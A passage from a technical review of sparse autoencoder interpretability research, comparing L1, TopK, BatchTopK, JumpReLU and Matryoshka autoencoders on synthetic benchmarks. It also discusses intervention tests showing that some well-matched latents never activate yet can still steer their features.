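L1 autoencoders did poorly on every measure when the hierarchy was deeper. But when feature strengths varied very widely, L1 matched the true directions better than any other method. All five methods detected features less accurately in that setting, since the weakest occurrences were hard to tell from interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why L1 did so well. This result contradicts the idea that an L1 penalty always leads to worse directions. In the standard version of the data, L1 also had no problem with dead latents if the penalty increased gradually at the start of training.

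These experiments also make it harder to define a correct L0. The inputs contain 34 features on average, but an L0 of about 25 suited most of the autoencoders, which had a quarter as many latents as there were features. In the later audit, Chanin found that the match to the true directions stayed high as L0 rose further, but detection accuracy usually fell after a clear peak.

The best-performing method differs between synthetic datasets. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present per input, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct L0. When some features were much rarer than others, every method explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

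The datasets test different abilities. Korznikov and colleagues' features have no hierarchy, which removes the main advantage of Matryoshka training. Their data also has 100 dimensions, compared with 768 in *SynthSAEBench*, so two random directions overlap almost three times as much. Their score counts every feature the dictionary misses, however rare, while *SynthSAEBench* scores only as many features as there are latents, so an autoencoder can do well on it without finding the rare ones. Korznikov and colleagues did not include L1 in their synthetic test, so the test does not directly compare newer methods with it.

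### Testing latents by intervention

A dictionary can contain a column in a feature's direction and still fail to detect the feature, because the encoder determines when the latent activates. Bal tested for this by changing latents and measuring the effect on the toy model's output. In one test, Bal presented a single feature and turned off its best-matching latent. If the match was good, the output for that feature should have fallen while the outputs for others stayed almost the same. In the other test, Bal turned the latent on when the feature was absent.

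Bal compared two TopK autoencoders, a good one with four active latents and a poor one with 13. In the good one, turning off the matching latent typically changed the intended feature about 169 times as much as it changed the other features on average. Turning off the latent had no effect for two of the 22 features, whose matching latents, as described earlier, point the opposite way and never activate.

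In the poor autoencoder, the best-matching latent never activated for 17 of the 22 features. Most of those 17 had no good match, because only about 11% of the features in that autoencoder passed the usual test of a cosine of at least 0.9. Bal's abstract nevertheless presents 17 of 22 as a failure rate among features that passed. At least one of the 17 was a real example of the problem, since its latent had a cosine of 0.92 but never activated.

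Bal later repeated the experiment with stricter control over numerical differences between runs. The good autoencoder again had two silent matches out of 22. In the poor one, 18 features passed the cosine test, and three of their latents never activated. Because the number of recovered features changed so much under the same settings, neither 17 of 22 nor 3 of 18 is a dependable estimate of how common the problem is.

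Some silent latents could still control their features. In the good autoencoder, giving one of them a negative activation raised its feature's output by 310 times the average change in the other features' outputs. A researcher could use such a latent to steer the model but could not detect the feature by monitoring the latent's activation.

Bal also tested the early L1 autoencoder for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts. For each concept, Bal estimated a direction from eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not, and lowered the cosine required for a match to 0.5 because these estimates were rough. Seven concepts matched a latent, and the latent for one of them never activated. With only seven cases, the true rate of matching latents that never activate could be anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and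 law, which could mean that it combines unrelated features or that the estimated directions were poor. Bal did not run the same test on a gated, TopK or Matryoshka autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, so the result does not show whether replacing L1 would have helped.
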